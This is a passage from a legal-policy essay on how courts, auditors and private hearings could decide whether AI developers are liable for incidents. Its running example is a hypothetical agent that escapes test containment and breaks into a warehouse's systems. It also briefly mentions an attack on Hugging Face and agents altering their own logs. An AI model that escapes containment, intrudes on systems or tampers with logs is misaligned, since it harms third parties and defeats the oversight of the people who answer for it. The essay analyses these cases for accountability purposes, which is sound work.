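An auditor who applied the formula strictly would excuse some developers that a jury would blame. If the barrier had cost $250,000, the formula would excuse the developer even at a 10% risk. Many jurors might still think that a one-in-ten chance of wrecking a stranger's business was too high. They might be right, since the warehouse owner had no say in the test and no share of the profits.

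A developer can also avoid liability for negligence for reasons unrelated to how careful it was. Spoiled food is property damage, but suppose the agent had only broken into a company's database, leaving everything intact, and the company had spent $2 million working out what had happened. Ramakrishnan says negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, which don't include this one. The developer would probably win even if the prior risk had been 90%. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall partly into this gap. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close it by borrowing from other laws that the agent would have broken if it were a person, such as the federal computer crime statute.

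### Gross negligence and strict liability

If only gross negligence counts, as under Ball's safe harbor, the developer in the warehouse case is excused at both levels of risk. At 10%, it saved $150,000 by accepting an expected loss of $200,000, which is a poor decision but hardly an extreme one. It might not be excused if agents had already escaped twice that month and it had restarted the test without changing anything. The law has no formula for when carelessness becomes gross, but a court might find it gross to skip a $5,000 precaution against an expected loss of $200,000.

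Under strict liability, the developer pays the $2 million however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The rule doesn't necessarily push the developer to buy a barrier that isn't worth its price. At a 5% risk, a company that expects to pay for every accident would compare an expected loss of $100,000 with the barrier's $150,000 price, skip the barrier, and compensate the warehouse if an accident happened. In theory, it takes the same precautions as it would under a perfectly applied negligence rule, but the warehouse doesn't bear the loss and no outsider has to estimate the risk.

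Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability on other grounds. Some failures come from behavior that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, so a court applying negligence law could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find that running or releasing the model was itself careless. If no barrier could have contained the agent, perhaps the developer shouldn't have run the test.

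He has two objections to strict liability. First, developers would pay for all the harm their models do but collect only part of the benefit, so they might withhold abilities that are useful on balance, such as finding flaws in software. Second, the threat of damages stops deterring a company when the harm would exceed everything it owns. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion under the safer release and $5 trillion under the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster bankrupts the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the company if it took extra care, so it has a reason to be careful. This is a good argument for allowing some excuse for the largest risks, provided that whoever grants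 it can tell whether a company was careful or only produced the paperwork.

### Estimating the risk afterward

Of the five tests, only reasonable care makes the warehouse verdict depend on whether the risk was 5% or 10%. The auditor has to estimate that risk after learning that the agent escaped. The law requires it to judge the developer by what the developer should have known beforehand, which people are bad at doing once they know the outcome.

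Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the auditor's task. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about whether a city should pay someone to tend a drawbridge each winter as a precaution against flooding. One group heard it as a planning hearing, before anything had happened. The others heard it as a trial, after ice and a loose barge had jammed under the untended bridge and flooded a bakery. Everyone had to compare the probability of a flood with a threshold calculated from the Hand formula.

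Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that only 24% of the planning group wanted to hire an operator, but 56.9% of those who knew about the flood said the city should have hired one. Those who knew also judged the flood to have been more likely. In one version of the trial, the judge warned participants about hindsight and told them to consider other ways events could have turned out, but this made no significant difference.

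These were students deciding alone, without the deliberation of a real jury, and they considered only one story. But Bigus and Georgiou cite later studies that also found that people who know about a bad outcome rate it as more foreseeable and the defendant as more negligent. Expertise doesn't seem to eliminate hindsight bias, since Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier work that found it in surgeons and other physicians. In the warehouse case, the bias would only have to raise an auditor's estimate from 5% to just over 7.5% to reverse the verdict.

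Not all of this is bias, because an accident is some evidence that the risk was high. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking that the true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 10%. The average is 7.5%, at which the barrier is just worth its cost. The escape was twice as likely if the true risk was 10%, so the auditor should now give that figure a probability of two-thirds. The average rises to about 8.3%, which means an expected loss of about $167,000, more than the barrier costs. This is a sound estimate of what the risk probably was, but it doesn't settle whether the developer has an excuse, because that depends on what the developer could have known before the escape.

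When courts can't observe how careful someone was, they face a related choice about whether to count the accident itself as evidence of carelessness. Pelled, in *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, finds that when precautions aren't very effective, courts' uncertainty about care already makes people too cautious, and counting the accident as evidence makes them even more cautious.

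*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* separates hindsight bias from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that whoever causes an accident must have been careless. An auditor could estimate the risk perfectly and still be prone to outcome bias. Auditors who want more work from the developer have a motive to be too lenient, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The developer could write down its estimate of the risk before each test. That would help, but a developer that knew a court might read the estimate would have a reason to understate the risk. It would be better for the auditor to give outside experts the documents from before the test, without telling them what happened, and ask them to estimate the risk. Legal scholars have proposed hiding the outcome from juries, but a jury can usually guess that there was an accident, because otherwise there would be no trial.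 An auditor could make the outcome harder to guess by mixing the file with those of tests that went smoothly. This wouldn't work for most serious incidents, because every expert would already have read about them.

### When a malfunction is evidence enough

This estimating is expensive, and in a negligence suit the injured party normally pays for its own side of it. The warehouse must first produce enough evidence of carelessness for a reasonable jury to find in its favor, or the judge will end the case. It must then persuade the jury that the developer was probably careless.

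Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction by the model should be enough to meet the first burden. The warehouse would show that the agent broke into its system and shut off the refrigeration. The jury could then find the developer negligent without hearing from an expert on network barriers, but it could also decide that the developer had been careful. In a stronger version of the proposal, the malfunction would also shift the second burden, so the developer would have to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care.

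The choice of version matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose the jury finds it equally likely that the prior risk was above or below 7.5%. The developer wins under the ordinary rule and should also win under the milder version, because the warehouse still has to persuade the jury. Under the stronger version, the developer loses.

He offers several definitions of a malfunction: the model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, violated a clear expectation of safety, or acted against its developer's specific intentions. The warehouse break-in fits all of them. Courts already do something similar with ordinary accidents. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from the accident alone if that type of accident usually happens because someone was careless.

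One reason for the proposal is that too few independent experts are available to testify as witnesses, as well as to work as auditors. An injured person might have all the right documents but no expert willing to explain them to a jury.

A possible drawback is that injured people would uncover less about how developers make decisions. Ramakrishnan thinks they would keep investigating, because proof of very bad conduct can bring much larger damages. He also considers it unfair to make someone with a good claim pay for an investigation mainly so that the public can learn from it.

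A malfunction seems to be strong evidence of carelessness when a chatbot on sale to the public encourages a teenager to kill himself. It seems to be weaker evidence when an agent escapes containment during a test, because developers run tests partly to find out how a model misbehaves. The escape is still some evidence of how good the containment was, but nobody knows what share of such escapes a careful developer would have prevented. Until that is known, the milder version seems safer, because hindsight makes juries more likely to find carelessness.

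Either version would change what a developer needs from an auditor. Today, an auditor's finding of no evidence of carelessness might be enough to defeat a weak claim. Under the stronger version, the developer would need a report showing what it did to prevent the escape and why that was enough. The proposal is also in tension with the presumption of reasonable care that California considered in 2025. A legislature that adopted both would have to decide what happens when a certified model malfunctions.

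Ramakrishnan also suggests a way to encourage audits without turning them into excuses. If a court found a developer liable, the developer would owe extra damages unless it had hired competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk. An audit would protect the developer from the extra damages but not from the original claim.

### Error, risky behavior and recklessness

People who work on safety in hospitals and aviation have their own way of sorting excusable conduct from the rest, which they call "just culture". Its purpose is to keep people reporting mistakes without excusing everything. In the version that David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, made popular in American hospitals, the response depends on the kind of conduct, and the severity of the outcome doesn't matter:

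- Error. An engineer means to block outside connections and mistypes a setting. Her manager consoles her and fixes the process that let one typo through.
- Risky behavior. She skips the connection check because everyone on her team skips it and nothing has ever gone wrong. Her manager coaches her and finds out why skipping it became normal.
- Recklessness. She knows that agents have been escaping and starts the test anyway, consciously ignoring a serious risk. Her manager disciplines her.

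Just culture was designed for individual workers, and it doesn't apply neatly to companies. An engineer can be excused for a typo, but a reasonable company expects typos and arranges for someone to catch them. An auditor that excused a developer because its engineer had made an honest mistake would be applying a rule for individuals to a company. Just culture is also mainly about discipline, so an engineer can keep her job under it while her employer still pays for the loss.

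In *Just Culture* (2007), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that whether an act counts as an error or as recklessness depends on who labels it. People with different jobs and interests will choose differently, so a colleague may see a normal shortcut where a prosecutor sees a crime. More precise definitions don't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which one fits. Dekker thinks arguments about where to draw the line miss the main issue. He would rather ask who has the authority to draw it, what part experts in the field play, and how well the law protects the information people gave to safety investigators.

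He is right about the vaguer tests. "Extreme departure" means whatever the person applying it thinks it means, and even the Hand formula lets that person choose the risk. But the choice of test matters too. In the warehouse case, the same honest auditor would excuse the developer under one test and not under another. A company that couldn't choose its auditor would still gain a great deal by persuading a legislature to replace reasonable care with gross negligence.

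### Which tests could a private auditor apply?

If ARI is right that applying a fixed standard is technical work and setting one is a policy judgment, that distinction should show which of the five tests a legislature could delegate to private auditors.

Compliance with the framework is the natural candidate for an excuse, but only if the framework is specific. An auditor can check compliance with a promise to block all outside connections during tests. If the promise is "appropriate containment", the auditor has to decide what is appropriate, and so sets the standard while appearing to apply it. Delegating the decision to auditors also doesn't change who wrote the promises, which is why ARI pairs delegation with federal minimum standards.

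Whether a developer followed industry custom also looks like a technical question, since an auditor could survey what other developers do. The auditor would have to choose which companies to compare and how many must share a practice before it counts as custom, but a regulator could settle both in advance. However, relying on custom would let the industry set its own standard. ARI rejects this, and would let proven industry practice inform the minimum without limiting it.

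Reasonable care is mostly unsuitable as a standard for private auditors to apply. Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size is easy, but the standard also requires political choices about which losses count, how to value a life, and whether it is acceptable at all to expose strangers to a risk because preventing it would cost more than the expected harm. Gross negligence is even less suitable because it has no formula.

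Strict liability may be one of the easiest standards to delegate to a private auditor, because being careful is no excuse under it. The auditor would have to establish whether the developer's agent caused the damage and how much the damage cost. These questions can be hard, and deciding which consequences are too remote for liability takes some judgment, but insurance adjusters do similar work every day.

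The distinction therefore holds up fairly well, but it limits what can be delegated. A standard is safe to delegate when someone has written down nearly everything it requires. The warehouse developer kept every written promise, and the accident happened because a barrier that nobody had required was missing. An auditor limited to written rules would have to excuse the developer. The auditor could still help with the reasonable-care question by estimating that the prior risk was, say, between 4% and 12%, and explaining what the developer knew at the time. A court could then decide whether a company that took that chance with someone else's property deserves to be excused.

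## Rules for a fair private hearing

Suppose a legislature went further and let a private body decide whether the warehouse developer deserved to be excused. The warehouse's owner would care about the procedure as much as the developer would, because a wrong decision could leave her with a $2 million loss and nobody to sue.

American lawyers often start from a list that Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, published in 1975. His article *Some Kind of Hearing* asked how much of a trial the government owes people before it takes away something like a job or a welfare payment. He discussed the elements of a fair hearing roughly in order of importance:

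1. an unbiased tribunal
2. notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it
3. a chance to argue against it
4. the right to call witnesses
5. the right to know the opposing evidence
6. a decision based only on the evidence presented
7. a lawyer
8. a record of the proceedings
9. a written statement of reasons
10. a hearing open to the public
11. review by a court

Friendly didn't think every hearing needed all eleven safeguards. He thought hearings with more serious consequences needed more of them, and an agency that did more than necessary on one could sometimes do less on another. He was wary of lawyers and cross-examination in small cases, where they can cost more than the dispute is worth.

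He was writing about the constitutional guarantee of due process, which restrains governments but not private companies. An auditor that only advises its client doesn't owe anyone a hearing. But if a statute ended the warehouse's claim because an auditor had ruled against it, that would be an act of the state, and a court would probably require much of the list.

### What each safeguard would require

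The owner first has to receive notice of the proceeding, the question it will decide and what she could lose. The notice should also name the standard of conduct, since the verdict can depend on it.

Notice is harder to give when there are many victims, or when some don't know they are victims. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950). A New York bank had pooled many small trusts and asked a court to approve its accounts, which would end the beneficiaries' right to complain of mismanagement. The bank had notified them only through a newspaper. The Court accepted newspaper notice for people the bank couldn't find, but required something better, such as a letter, for those whose addresses it knew. The same rule would work for AI incidents. A developer whose agent had broken into 300 companies could write to each one it had identified and publish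 a notice for the rest.

Both sides then need a chance to be heard. The developer would explain why it left out the network barrier, and the warehouse might call an expert from one of the two companies that use such a barrier. Written arguments are enough for most technical points. An oral hearing matters more when the case depends on whether to believe someone, such as an engineer who says nobody told her about an earlier escape.

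Access to the file is likely to cause the most trouble. The owner can't respond to a log she hasn't seen, but the log may contain trade secrets or a working method of attack. Courts often let a party's lawyers and experts read such material if they agree not to show it to their client. A private body could do this by contract. It should also ignore any evidence that the developer won't show to the owner's representatives, since otherwise the developer could win with documents they had no chance to challenge.

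Both sides need to see the decider's disclosures before the hearing, because rules on who picks and pays the decider don't help a party who discovers a conflict of interest too late. Someone other than the decider should rule on any objection.

The rules should also state who has to prove what, and how convincingly. Suppose an auditor thinks it 60% likely that the developer took reasonable care. The developer wins if it only has to show that this is more likely than not, but loses if it needs "clear and convincing" evidence. If the rules don't say who has the burden of proof, an auditor can write that it found no evidence of carelessness, which may be true only because it saw very little evidence.

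Written reasons should give the facts, the evidence for them, the standard applied and an answer to the losing side's best argument. Judge Friendly thought that having to justify a decision helps to prevent wrong ones. Separating the facts from the judgment of fault, as in air crash investigations, would also help. The body should publish its reasons and remove only what would do real damage if published, and the developer shouldn't make the final decision on what to remove.

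Deadlines protect both sides from delay, but if an auditor misses one, the developer shouldn't win by default. The warehouse should be free to go to court. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar failure in *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982). An Illinois worker had filed a discrimination complaint with a state commission, which had 120 days to hold a conference but mistakenly scheduled it five days late. The state's highest court held that the missed deadline ended his claim. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the claim was a form of property, and the state couldn't destroy it because of its own officials' error.

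### When records are missing

A developer that kept poor records could benefit from every rule about proof, because nobody could prove what the records would have shown. Courts have long dealt with this through the adverse inference. If a party can't produce evidence it should have kept, the court may assume that the evidence would have hurt that party.

The classic example is *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case from 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it. The boy sued but couldn't prove what the stones were worth. The judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

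Modern American courts are more cautious with electronic records. Under a federal rule from 2015, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost data was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to keep it from the other side. This rule would do little in many AI incidents. If an agent altered the logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did in small tests, or the developer never turned logging on, it's possible that no one at the company intended to hide anything.

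A legislature could write a stronger rule that lists the records an AI developer must keep. If a developer failed to keep them, whatever its motive, a tribunal would assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. In the warehouse case, suppose the developer has lost the logs of its previous 20 tests, and the two sides disagree about whether an agent had escaped before. The tribunal would assume that one had, unless the developer could show otherwise from another source, such as its internet provider's traffic records. That assumption might raise the estimated risk above 7.5% and make the developer negligent.

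The presumption should cover only what the missing records would have shown. If the barrier had cost $5 million, an earlier escape wouldn't make it worth buying to avoid a $2 million loss, so the developer would still be excused under the Hand formula.

A rule that counts missing or withheld records against a developer would matter more to a private auditor than to a court, because the auditor may be unable to compel the developer to hand them over. The main danger is that a trivial gap in the paperwork could decide a large case, so the law should list the required records in advance.

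### How much procedure is enough

All these safeguards together would amount to something close to a trial, so a legislature that turned to private auditors to save time might gain little. The Supreme Court set out its test for which safeguards are worth having in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after reading his medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire, and offered him a full hearing only afterward. The Court weighed three things: Eldridge's interest in the payments, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the likely value of more safeguards, and the cost to the government. It upheld the procedure because medical reports were fairly reliable, Eldridge could recover his back payments if he won, and earlier hearings for everyone would have been expensive.

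The same three factors give very different answers for two kinds of incident finding:

| Factor | The finding bars victims' claims | The finding affects only certification |
|---|---|---|
| Interest at stake | The warehouse could lose $2 million for good, and a badly injured person could lose far more | The developer might lose customers or have to pay for another audit; victims can still sue |
| Risk of error, and value of more procedure | High, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and the victim's questions could expose gaps | Lower, since a written reply would correct many factual mistakes and the next audit could correct more |
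| Cost | Months of work and perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, but in few cases | The same expense at every audit of every developer |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finding would bar claims worth $40 million, and that a hearing with access to the file would cut the chance of wrongly excusing the incident from 20% to 10%. The hearing would save victims $4 million on average, so it would be well worth a cost of $600,000. If a wrong certification decision would cost the developer $500,000, the same improvement would be worth only $50,000, so the developer should get written notice, a chance to reply and reasons for the decision, but not a trial.

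This kind of arithmetic omits the value people place on being heard, whether or not it changes the result. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, raised this objection soon after the Court's decision. A grieving parent may care more about being heard than about a few percentage points of accuracy.

The two columns also overlap. A certificate that triggers a safe harbor belongs in the first column, even if the auditor issued it long before anyone was hurt. Nobody can notify people who don't yet know they will be victims, so the fairest solution is to let them challenge the certificate when they sue.

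The Constitution may not require even that. The Court noted in *Logan* that states remain free to create immunities, so a legislature could probably decide that certified developers aren't liable for ordinary carelessness. It would have less freedom to let an auditor reject a particular claim after the accident, because that looks much more like deciding a case. The victim might recover nothing under either law, but she would have a stronger right to a hearing under the second.

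### Domain-name panels

Private bodies already decide thousands of disputes a year about internet addresses. Anyone who registers a name ending in .com accepts the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy as part of the contract. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, adopted the policy in 1999 to deal with people who register other companies' trademarks as domain names to sell or exploit them.

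The trademark owner files a complaint with an approved provider, such as the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The owner has to prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The holder has 20 days to reply. One or three panelists, usually trademark lawyers, then decide from the documents, normally within 14 days of their appointment. They can cancel the name or transfer it, but they can't award money. If a party ignores the rules without a good reason, the panel may draw whatever inferences it considers appropriate.

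A simple WIPO case costs the complainant $1,500 and takes about two months. The provider publishes nearly every decision in full. A holder who loses has ten business days to file a lawsuit, which stops the transfer.

WIPO received 6,168 cases in 2024. Complainants have won about 95% of the cases it decided in recent years. This doesn't necessarily show bias, since most holders never reply and many of the names are blatant imitations. But in 2001 the Canadian law professor Michael Geist studied more than 3,000 decisions and found that complainants won 83% of cases before a single panelist, whom the provider chose, and 60% before three panelists, when both sides had a say in the selection. Part of the gap must come from the cases themselves, because a holder with a good defense is more likely to pay for a larger panel. Complainants also choose the provider. They won least often at eResolution,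 which attracted few cases and closed later that year.

### Independent medical review

The party with more money usually brings a domain-name case, whereas medical review starts with the patient, who is the weaker party. When a Californian's health plan refuses a treatment as unnecessary or experimental, she can ask the state's Department of Managed Health Care for an independent review, normally after complaining to the plan. The review costs her nothing, and the plan has to send its records within three business days. An outside organization under contract to the state assigns one or more doctors with relevant expertise and no ties to the plan. They usually have 30 days to decide, or three if her health is in immediate danger.

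If the doctors split evenly, the patient wins. The decision binds the plan, but the patient can still go to court. The department publishes the decisions in a searchable database without the patients' names.

The program handles several thousand cases a year, and roughly 70% of the patients get the treatment they asked for, including some whose plans approved it before the review finished. That rate can't be applied to all refusals, because few patients appeal and those who persist presumably have better cases than most. KFF, a health policy research group, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023. The government's reversal rate in *Mathews* was similarly either 58.6% or 3.3%, depending on which cases one counted.

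Since 2013, California has used a similar procedure for injured workers, with very different results. The reviewers issue more than 100,000 decisions a year and uphold about 90% of the refusals. Maximus, a government contractor, has run both programs, so the choice of organization probably doesn't explain the difference. The workers' cases include many repeated requests for drugs, and the reviewers apply a state treatment guideline.

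An injured worker who loses can appeal only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, bias or a plain factual error. If she wins the appeal, another reviewer decides the case, because a judge isn't allowed to make the medical decision. The law keeps reviewers' names confidential, so she can't easily check them for conflicts of interest. This process may be tolerable for a decision about physical therapy, but it would be a poor way to decide whether someone could sue over a death.

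### Which features suit AI incidents

The most useful idea in the health-plan program is that its decisions bind only one side. A private body could order a developer to pay the warehouse but could not stop the warehouse from suing. Developers would object that the hearing could never finally clear them, even though it could order them to pay. A legislature could limit the scheme to smaller losses, say under $5 million, where a quick payment might cost the developer less than a lawsuit even if it had a good defense.

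Private hearings on AI incidents could also adopt free access for the injured person, short deadlines, published reasons, a rule for ties, and the domain-name panels' freedom to draw inferences from a party's silence. Registrants accept those panels by contract, and a developer could similarly agree to private hearings as a condition of a license. The injured person usually has no contract with the developer, so nobody can assume that she agreed to a private hearing.

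Other features work only because the disputes are small and similar. A panelist can compare a web address with a trademark in an afternoon, and a doctor can read one patient's chart. The Hugging Face investigators, by contrast, had far more material than they could read. Domain-name panels apply the same three-part test in every case, and a court can order the return of a name that a panel wrongly transferred.

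Having many decisions also helps outsiders check for bias. Geist could compare panels because he had thousands of decisions. If auditors ruled on a dozen serious incidents a year, a researcher might wait decades to find out whether one auditor was unusually lenient. Each AI hearing would therefore need better safeguards.

### What AI laws give developers, auditors and victims

American laws and bills on AI auditors provide no hearing on whether an incident was excusable. Their hearings are for developers facing government action and auditors facing the loss of their status.

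The FRONTIER Act, a bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most complete procedure. It applies when the Secretary of Commerce orders a developer to suspend or restrict a model. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before any order is issued. If the Secretary issues a provisional order, the developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The developer can see everything the Secretary relied on. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and a final order must include written reasons and can be challenged in court. The procedure is weakest on the first item on Friendly's list, an unbiased tribunal, because the Secretary both issues the order and appoints the hearing officer.

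The bill gives a developer much less procedural protection when an IVO criticizes it. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer has 14 days to reply, and the IVO then has seven days to assess the reply. There is no appeal. Simultaneous delivery stops the developer from softening the report before the department reads it, but the department may also read an error before the developer can correct it.

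A favorable report has no comparable check, because the only party with a right to reply has no reason to complain. This matters most in the yearly compliance audit. If a developer has broken its own safety framework, the auditor's report must include an explanation of the deviation "and its rationale". The developer can supply that rationale, and nobody has the right to dispute it, even though this is the closest the bill comes to requiring a private auditor to address excuses.

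California's AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. Before the state removes an auditor from the registry, it must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, but the state may decide not to investigate. The auditor must give the company it audited a report that includes any important gaps in the evidence, and must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The FRONTIER Act sets a five-year retention period for assessments. Both rules preserve the audit's records, but neither specifies what a court should assume if the developer's own logs are missing.

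SB 813, California's law on IVOs, leaves the procedures for suspending them to a state agency. The agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. GovBuddy's copy of the law lists consumer groups only among those the agency can consult "as appropriate". Illinois's audit law, SB 315, sets rules for the auditor's independence and access to materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). State officials enforce it, and the bill gave private citizens no right to sue under it, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains.

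Europe's AI Act has a clearer rule. It requires some high-risk systems to have a certificate from a "notified body", which is often a private company. The body must give reasons if it suspends or withdraws a certificate, and all its decisions, including those to grant certificates, must be open to appeal. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have opened appeals to "parties having a legitimate interest", which might have included an injured person. The final text dropped the phrase and doesn't specify who can appeal.

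#### The missing party

Victims have very little standing in any of these systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public can report a critical safety incident, but the Commerce Department must review only a developer's report and can choose whether to review one from the public. A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 made the same distinction, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). An official would therefore have to read the developer's account of the warehouse break-in, but not the warehouse owner's.

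She would also struggle to find out what an IVO had concluded. The U.S. House of Representatives' text requires the developer to publish a redacted report and describe why it removed anything. If the redactions go too far, the Commerce Department or an attorney general can start a review, but the owner can't. Reports held by the department are exempt from public-records requests. If a catastrophe seriously injured her and she sued the IVO for willful misconduct, she couldn't demand its documents until the court had resolved any early motion to dismiss. To survive that motion, she would have to describe the misconduct convincingly without having seen most of the evidence.

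These gaps are easier to defend while audits only check compliance, because a routine audit may have no victim and would be unworkable if every critic of the company could take part. The gaps become much more serious if a finding can affect a lawsuit. Some legislatures could still fill them before any auditor begins work. For example, the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* ordered a study of whether the state should have IVOs, with a report due by November 1, 2026.

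A workable rule would give standing to anyone whose claim the finding could weaken. That person could submit evidence, propose questions for the developer, see the file through a representative and receive the reasons for the decision. When thousands of people have similar claims, one representative could act for all of them. American courts generally hold that a judgment doesn't bind someone who neither took part in the case nor was represented in it. Under the same principle, a developer could rely on a favorable private finding only against people who had a real chance to contest it.

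## Building opposition into a private determination

An audit normally involves only a developer and an auditor, and neither has the job of arguing that the developer was at fault. In court, the warehouse owner's lawyer would do that. A careful auditor may think of the same arguments, but it must also judge them, and nobody will point out any it has missed.

A right of reply for the developer alone can bias the result further. Brundage and colleagues sensibly want audits to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors. But suppose a draft report contains ten errors, five that hurt the developer and five that help it. The developer will point out the first five and has no reason to mention the others. The final report will contain fewer errors than the draft, but all of them will favor the developer.

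Adversarial review gives someone the task, the information and the motive to argue against a proposed finding. A private determination can include it in several ways, and experiments give some idea of what it would achieve.

### Evidence for and against opposition

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known experiments on this question in the 1970s. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a fictional stabbing case. The students bought facts with points they wanted to keep, then chose which facts to present to the judge. The researchers told some students, the partisans, to win for their client, and these students believed their pay depended partly on the verdict. They told the others, the neutrals, to help the judge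 reach a fair decision. The researchers controlled how many facts favored each side and later combined the students' presentations in pairs.

| Who presented the facts | When the facts were split 50–50, the judge received | When the facts were split 25–75, the judge received |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutrals | 50–50 | 25–75 |
| One partisan and one neutral | 60–40 in the partisan's favor | 33–67 if the partisan had the weaker side; 12–88 if the partisan had the stronger side |
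| Two partisans | 50–50 | 36–64 |

An audit most resembles the middle row, with the developer as the partisan and the auditor as the neutral. Adding a second partisan removed the skew when the evidence was balanced. When the evidence favored one side, two partisans made the weaker side look stronger than it was, so an opponent could make a careful developer look somewhat less careful than it is.

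Opposition didn't produce more evidence overall. Partisans searched harder than neutrals only when most of the facts were against them, buying about 26 facts to the neutrals' 20. That is encouraging for AI incidents, because the developer supplies most of the file and so most of the facts will usually be against an opponent at the start.

An earlier experiment, published in 1972, tested the people who decide. Diamond and Zeisel describe it in *Procedural Justice*, their 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book of the same name. Some participants first heard about similar cases in which most defendants had broken the law. Everyone then heard 50 statements about a new case, 25 for each side. The earlier cases influenced the verdict more when one person read all the statements than when two opposing presenters divided them. Opposition might similarly reduce the bias of an auditor that has come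 to trust a developer after months of working with it.

Diamond and Zeisel's first main objection was that each student had only one case, whereas a busy lawyer with a weak case may neglect it to work on a better one. Their second was that the experiments compared American trials with something close to a parody of European ones, since lawyers represent both sides in real European trials too. That is a good reason not to use the results to rank legal systems, but it matters less here because an audit in which one neutral party collects and weighs all the evidence is closer to the parody than any European court is.

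Economists who have modeled the question disagree. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that an arbitrator does better by hearing both sides than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither method is always better. In their model, the opposing parties know more but produce only the evidence most favorable to them, while a neutral investigator knows less but reports the average of its evidence.

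Opponents also bring their own bias. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sex offenders' risk of reoffending. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. After a two-day training workshop and a meeting with a real lawyer, the experts all scored the same four files with the same standard instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have scored an offender higher than about 80% of the defense experts did. Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

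These experts leaned toward the side they thought had hired them, even though they had little to gain from a high or low score. Engineers hired to attack or defend a developer's excuse will probably lean too. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how lawyers interpret evidence and what they believe about their own case. So whoever argues against the excuse should have no vote on it. The decider could also hire its own expert for the most important technical questions, without telling the expert which side each answer would help.

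### An advocate against the excuse

The simplest design is to appoint a lawyer, with technical help, whose only job is to argue that the incident was not excusable. The advocate would start work when the auditor did and see everything the auditor saw, including the draft finding. She could send the developer questions and ask for more records. If the auditor proposed to find the developer at fault, the advocate's work would be mostly over, because the developer would contest the finding.

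This is the only design that assigns someone to argue against excusing a near miss. When an agent escapes but does no damage, there is no victim who could hire a lawyer to make that argument.

It is less clear how hard an appointed advocate would fight. The forensic experts' scores suggest that merely being told which side you are on has a real effect. But the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that people facing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to disagree, thought less creatively about a problem than people facing someone who really disagreed. A bonus for defeating the excuse would make the advocate try harder but also encourage her to exaggerate. It seems better to pay her a fixed fee from a central fund and publish her arguments so that other lawyers can judge her work.

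The auditor should not choose the opposing advocate, since an advocate who wants to be invited back will learn which objections annoy the auditor. An advocate also can't make up for a narrow investigation. In the Hugging Face case, an advocate would have wanted to know who approved the restart on July 7, but the agreed terms excluded that question. The advocate would need the power to object to the terms before the work began.

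### Lawyers for the people harmed

A victim's own lawyer has a stronger motive than an appointed advocate and may have better information. The warehouse owner knows which of her systems the agent entered, what her alarms recorded and when the developer first called her, and an appointed advocate might not think to ask her about these things.

Victims have other reasons not to fight, though. If the developer offers the owner $1.8 million to settle, she will probably accept and her lawyer will stop pursuing the case, even if other developers would have learned something from it. When an incident costs 100,000 people $20 each, none of them has much reason to hire anyone. An appointed advocate could pursue the case in both situations.

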